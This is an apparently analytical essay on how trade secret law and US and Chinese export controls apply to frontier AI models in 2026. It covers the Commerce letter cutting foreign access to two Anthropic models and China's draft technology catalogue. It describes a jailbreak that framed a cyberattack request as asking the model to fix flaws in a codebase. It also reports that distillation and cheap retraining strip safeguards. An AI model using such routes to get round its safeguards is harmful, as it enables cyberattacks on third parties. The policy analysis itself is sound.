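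Some evidence also suggests that distillation matters. The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. This single anonymous account does not show how good GLM-5.5 would have been without distilled data. If it is accurate, though, American developers have slowed a competitor by technical means before any court has decided whether distillation is illegal.

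### Secrecy and a dangerous model

Suppose a closed model can write working cyberattacks. Trade secret law gives its developer a good reason to guard the weights, because a developer who handles them carelessly could lose the right to sue over them. If an employee copies the file, the developer can ask a court for an injunction and, in extraordinary circumstances, for an order to seize the copy before the employee learns of the case. Prosecutors can charge the employee without proving that the model is dangerous.

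But trade secret law protects the developer's investment, not the people whom the cyberattacks would harm. If a careless developer lets its weights leak, it loses the secret, but trade secret law does not make it compensate anyone for the resulting attacks. Nor can officials use trade secret law to stop a developer from publishing its weights, because the secret is the developer's to give away.

Keeping weights secret also does not stop others from developing the same ability. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Zhipu was already on the Entity List. Whether or not Zhipu had used distillation, the secrecy of Mythos's weights had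 delayed it by only a few months.

If distillation did contribute, the student model might not learn the teacher's refusals. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that foreign developers who distill American models can remove their safeguards. According to the House committees, stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's published model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

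Developers can also use trade secrecy to withhold information about a dangerous model. California's SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to check whether a risk assessment is sound. The Court of Justice took a stricter approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring. A company that cites trade secrets as its reason for not explaining a decision must show the claimed secrets to the authority or court, which then decides what the person affected may see.

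An employee who knows that a model is dangerous may hesitate to report it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and training a model that can write cyberattacks is not necessarily illegal. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. Other employees would still have to suspect that someone had broken the law for the federal act to protect them.

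## June to December 2026: Washington controls access to a model, Beijing the transfer of weights

Trade secret law lets a developer decide who may use its model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode that decision for two of Anthropic's models by requiring an export license before any foreigner could use them, even though the weights stayed on the company's servers. In October, Chinese officials proposed a rule that would treat sending a powerful model's weights abroad as an export but would let foreigners keep using the model over the internet.

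### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

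The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

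Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities, but the company expected someone to find one eventually. It argued that no leading developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall it.

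The administration described a much more serious problem. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

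Anthropic's comparison with other models is its best argument, because switching off one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But a single demonstration does not show the most a jailbreak could do. A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so asking for repairs is a natural way to get around a filter that blocks attacks.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributed the decision behind the letter to the government's own assessment of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call", he said, as quoted by S&P Global (2026). He named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, did not have to approve the letter.

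Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter on June 26. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply that model to American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the model for the general public. On June 30, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, Commerce withdrew the restriction. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal.

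### The powers Commerce cited

BIS usually restricts exports through published rules such as the AI Diffusion Rule. It can also privately "inform" a single company by letter that it needs a license for a certain kind of export, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter was broader, covering every foreign person in the world.

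The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two powers. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd basis for excluding all foreigners, and notes that the letter did not explain what those agencies could do with either model. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk, but considers a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented.

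A Russian intelligence officer can pose as an American customer just as easily as a Canadian one, and the letter did not require a license for Americans. The risk of impersonation therefore doesn't explain why the letter required one for Canadians.

The second power, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (the statute behind the EAR), fits better because it isn't tied to particular countries. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. But these are still controls on exports and transfers, so the section does not settle whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

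### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

The letter defined the restricted transactions as sending or taking the models out of the United States, or releasing them to a foreign person. A release to a foreign person inside the country would be a deemed export. Under the EAR, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad.

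Both definitions are hard to apply to a hosted model. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights do not go to Canada. When a Canadian uses it in Texas, she receives text but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that technology is released only if something reveals it. Potential access is not enough, and Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's statement that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough either. For example, an engineer who reads the drawings of a chipmaking machine has received the technology for building it, but a visitor who watches the machine from a walkway has not.

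BIS had also consistently held that letting people use software remotely is not in itself an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on widely and that were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Under this approach, an American company can run controlled engineering software on a server in Texas and let a customer in Brazil use it through a browser without exporting anything, unless it also sends the customer source code or other technology.

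Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software. This argument looks weak, although Harvard Law Review describes it as plausible. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people as a service, but that did not publish the weights. Arguing that the weights were public would also have undermined the company's claim to them as a trade secret.

### Weights, answers or any access

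Rozenshtein says the government might have been trying to control the weights, certain dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model. Each kind of control would affect different people.

The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, even though ECCN 4E091, the entry that named them, was no longer enforced and BIS has since deleted it. A license requirement for weights would cover a developer sending the file to a data center abroad and foreign employees working with it in California, but not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weaknesses that worried the government, and that over time it would make it much harder for American companies to recruit foreign specialists.

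Outputs can be controlled technology too, because the EAR define technology by what the information is for. If the design for a part of an advanced radar needs a license, it needs one whether an engineer or a model produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that the separate regulations for military items would probably control in at least one of the categories tested, according to an assessment made with help from an expert in those regulations.

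The testers asked straightforward questions without jailbreaks, which shows that the problem existed even for users with no special skill in getting around safeguards. They did not build anything from the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong. The tests also do not show how often models produce such information.

The Just Security article argues that when a hosted model gives a foreign user controlled information, the exporter is the company that developed the model and provided access to it. The user is the recipient, and the company decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

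The exclusion for published information would cover many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine public facts into an unpublished design, and sending that design to one user does not publish it.

A provider could hardly enforce such a rule answer by answer. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the result also depends on the recipient. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African working in Ohio, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has seconds to reply and can't verify its user's location or citizenship. The provider would have to either block whole fields of engineering or accept that it would sometimes break the law.

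A developer has more control over its own staff. It can record what foreign employees ask internal models, restrict who can use the models without safeguards, and train people in the rules. Universities and defense companies already do this under technology control plans.

Restricting all access affects by far the most people, including a Canadian accountant who only wants help with a spreadsheet. It is quick to apply because it requires no judgment about individual answers. Of the three approaches, only this one would explain why Anthropic had to cut off every foreign customer, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with the EAR.

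### The best argument for the letter

The government can argue that a model that writes cyberattacks differs from the engineering software on the Texas server because the model's output may itself be controlled information. The EAR restrict some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and instructions for developing or using these tools could count as technology. If a jailbreak defeats the filters, nobody can predict which prompt will produce such instructions. A ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution against exports that Anthropic could not reliably prevent.

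Writing three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein thought that the government's authority was at least plausible, but that a blanket ban would require proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The text made this argument harder to sustain, because it named the two models but did not mention particular outputs or identify the controlled items that the models could help someone develop. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are at most potential access, which BIS itself had said was not a release.

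The government could also point to distillation. If a Chinese company can train its own model on Claude's answers, access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering object code. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. By that reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access a release.

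That reply is good but incomplete. The EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule but contain no similar exclusion for a model's answers. Distillation may also be more useful to a competitor than reconstructed source code, since it can improve a model without revealing how the original works.

A better objection is that distillation takes a very large number of answers. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk use, or on accounts linked to competing developers, but hardly a ban on asking one question. The student model also does not receive the teacher's weights. If learning to imitate a product's performance counted as a release of technology, every sale of an advanced machine would release the technology for building it.

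The Treasury's sanctions on Russia restrict certain remote, cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, which governs many kinds of transactions with foreigners and bars controls on "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can rely on the Treasury's approach to broaden the meaning of "release" in the EAR.

The letter was probably within Commerce's powers where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights themselves, but it probably went beyond the EAR where it applied to customers. A narrower order about exploit code would have been easier to defend legally, but Anthropic would have had to enforce it with the safeguards that the government did not trust.

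### A customer's lawsuit and a bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model and its answers were informational materials. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether access is an export.

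Courts often dismiss a case once there is nothing left to stop, but they may still rule if the defendant could repeat its conduct. Kessler's testimony would help Legion argue that the conduct could recur. According to S&P Global, he told the House committee that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they ignore the process in President Trump's June executive order. Under that order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

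A company that has just lost access to its own product may rather negotiate than spend a year in court, so the threat of another letter can influence developers even if the legal theory behind it is wrong. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies, without transparent rules that apply to everyone.

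In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending on June 30. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. That is a reasonable inference, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

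The November 2026 BIS rule that deleted the entry for weights also deals with remote access to chips in foreign data centers, but not with remote access to models. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could use a temporary category of the control list, meant for new technologies, to publish a control describing the technical features that concern it. Other developers could then check whether their models met the description before releasing them.

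### China's Announcement No. 48

Beijing had also considered restricting foreigners' access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed restricting access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The proposal that followed in October did not restrict such access.

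On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Exporting a restricted technology requires a license. The draft adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The 23 in AI concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

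In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for the ministry explained how the catalogue would apply to models. The test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is therefore an export, but letting foreigners use the same model through an API, an app, a website or an online software service is not.

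The spokesperson also excluded lightweight versions that run locally on a user's device. This is harder to reconcile with the test, because some weights do leave China in that case. Presumably officials think such versions are too small to matter much, but a small model can be good at one dangerous task.

### Which models the draft covers

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026), lists thresholds in the draft such as more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities that rank among the world's top ten. BIS used the same operations figure in ECCN 4E091, and California and New York use it in their safety laws. None of those rules measures the size of the file, as the parameter threshold does.

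The two can give very different results, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights, as Kimi K3 does, but uses 50 billion of them at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The computation is roughly

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

or less than a tenth of 10²⁶. A threshold based on computation would miss this model, while the limit of two trillion parameters would catch it. But a developer could also distill the model into one with 200 billion weights, which would fall below both thresholds and might keep many of its abilities.

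A top-ten ranking comes closer to measuring what a model can do, but it depends on which tests officials use. It is also relative, so a model that ranks ninth in October could rank fifteenth in December because competitors have released better ones, while remaining just as capable of harm.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft would prohibit exporting models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and restrict the export of those trained on important data, a less sensitive class. Like the FTC's deletion orders, this part of the draft depends on where the training data came from. It protects the state's secrets and has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

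AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, fall under the restrictions if they perform well enough. The draft prohibits exporting agents that are specifically or mainly for use in defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

Unusually, the draft also names a dangerous capability. The prohibited list includes AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. The ministry's spokesperson warned that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure and defense systems. The entries in the American AI Diffusion Rule did not mention model capabilities.

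A program built to produce malware fits the first entry, but it is less clear whether either entry covers a general-purpose model with these abilities. Kimi K3 attempted a simulated network intrusion in government tests, but it can also write recipes and correct homework. If every model that can write malicious code counted, many leading models would be on the prohibited list, which would contradict the ministry's assurance that most AI technology can still leave China freely. Officials therefore probably mean specialized tools.

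### Publishing weights under the draft

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, much as American rules exclude published technology. Unlike the United States, however, China treats the open-source release of an AI technology as an export, according to the ministry. The release qualifies for an automatic license, and the spokesperson said that developers could "basically" export as soon as they had filed.

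A Chinese company could also get an automatic license in some cases where it keeps control of the technology abroad, such as when it deploys a model on its own overseas cloud. A foreign bank that wants the weights on its own servers would need an ordinary license if the model is restricted.

Although the catalogue is only a draft, the Ministry of Commerce has required registration since October 16. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must report the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the approximate revenue. The duty covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for use abroad, and changes of ownership or control to a foreign party. It also applies to exports that were under way when the announcement came out. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

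DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that both had then completed open-source releases and licensed technology for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that AI companies can continue selling their products "as usual". The two registrations suggest that the process can take less than a week. They are little evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them, and the only report of the registrations comes from media close to the government.

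The public could comment until November 15. As of early December 2026, the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the registration duty still applies, but companies do not yet need licenses under the new entries.

### Two ways of containing a dangerous model

The table compares the positions of two hypothetical developers, each with a hosted model that can write working cyberattacks. One is American and has received a letter like Anthropic's. The other is Chinese, and its model is restricted under the draft.

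| What happens | American letter | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses the model through an API | License needed | Not an export |
| A foreign employee uses the model inside the country | License needed | Probably not an export |
| The developer installs the weights on a foreign customer's servers | License needed | License needed |
| The developer runs the weights on its own servers abroad | License needed | Automatic license available |
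| The developer publishes the weights | Probably no license needed | Automatic license available |

The American letter is much better than the Chinese draft at stopping misuse of a hosted model. Anthropic cut off both models within hours, and because it had not published the weights, customers had no copies to run. The draft would do nothing about a foreign criminal who used a Chinese model through an API to write an attack. The provider would have to notice and close the account, or officials would have to act under some other law.

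But the letter's restriction on foreigners is a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. The shutdown applied to everyone only because Anthropic couldn't identify its American customers. If it had been able to, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5, while a hospital in Denmark could not have used it to find weaknesses in its own network.

Restricting the transfer of weights keeps a model where its developer can still repair or withdraw it. Yet China's draft is strictest on private transfers to customers, who can be identified, and much less strict on publication, which makes the weights available to everyone.

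Yuyuan Tantian defends openness by arguing that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so open weights let researchers around the world examine it and build safety tools. That is true, and the British and American governments assessed Kimi K3 without training a comparable model. But tests done after the weights are published come too late to contain the model.

American export law gives officials even less control over publication. If the usual exclusion for published material applied, Anthropic would have needed a license to let a Canadian use Fable 5, but not to post the model's weights on a public website.

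China's draft would at least require the developer to file before publishing a restricted model. Officials could then test the model, and they could stop granting licenses automatically if open models became more dangerous. They could also classify a model as technology for generating malicious code, for which no license would be available. For now, however, developers classify their own technology, and a developer that wants to publish a model has a strong incentive to describe it as a general assistant.
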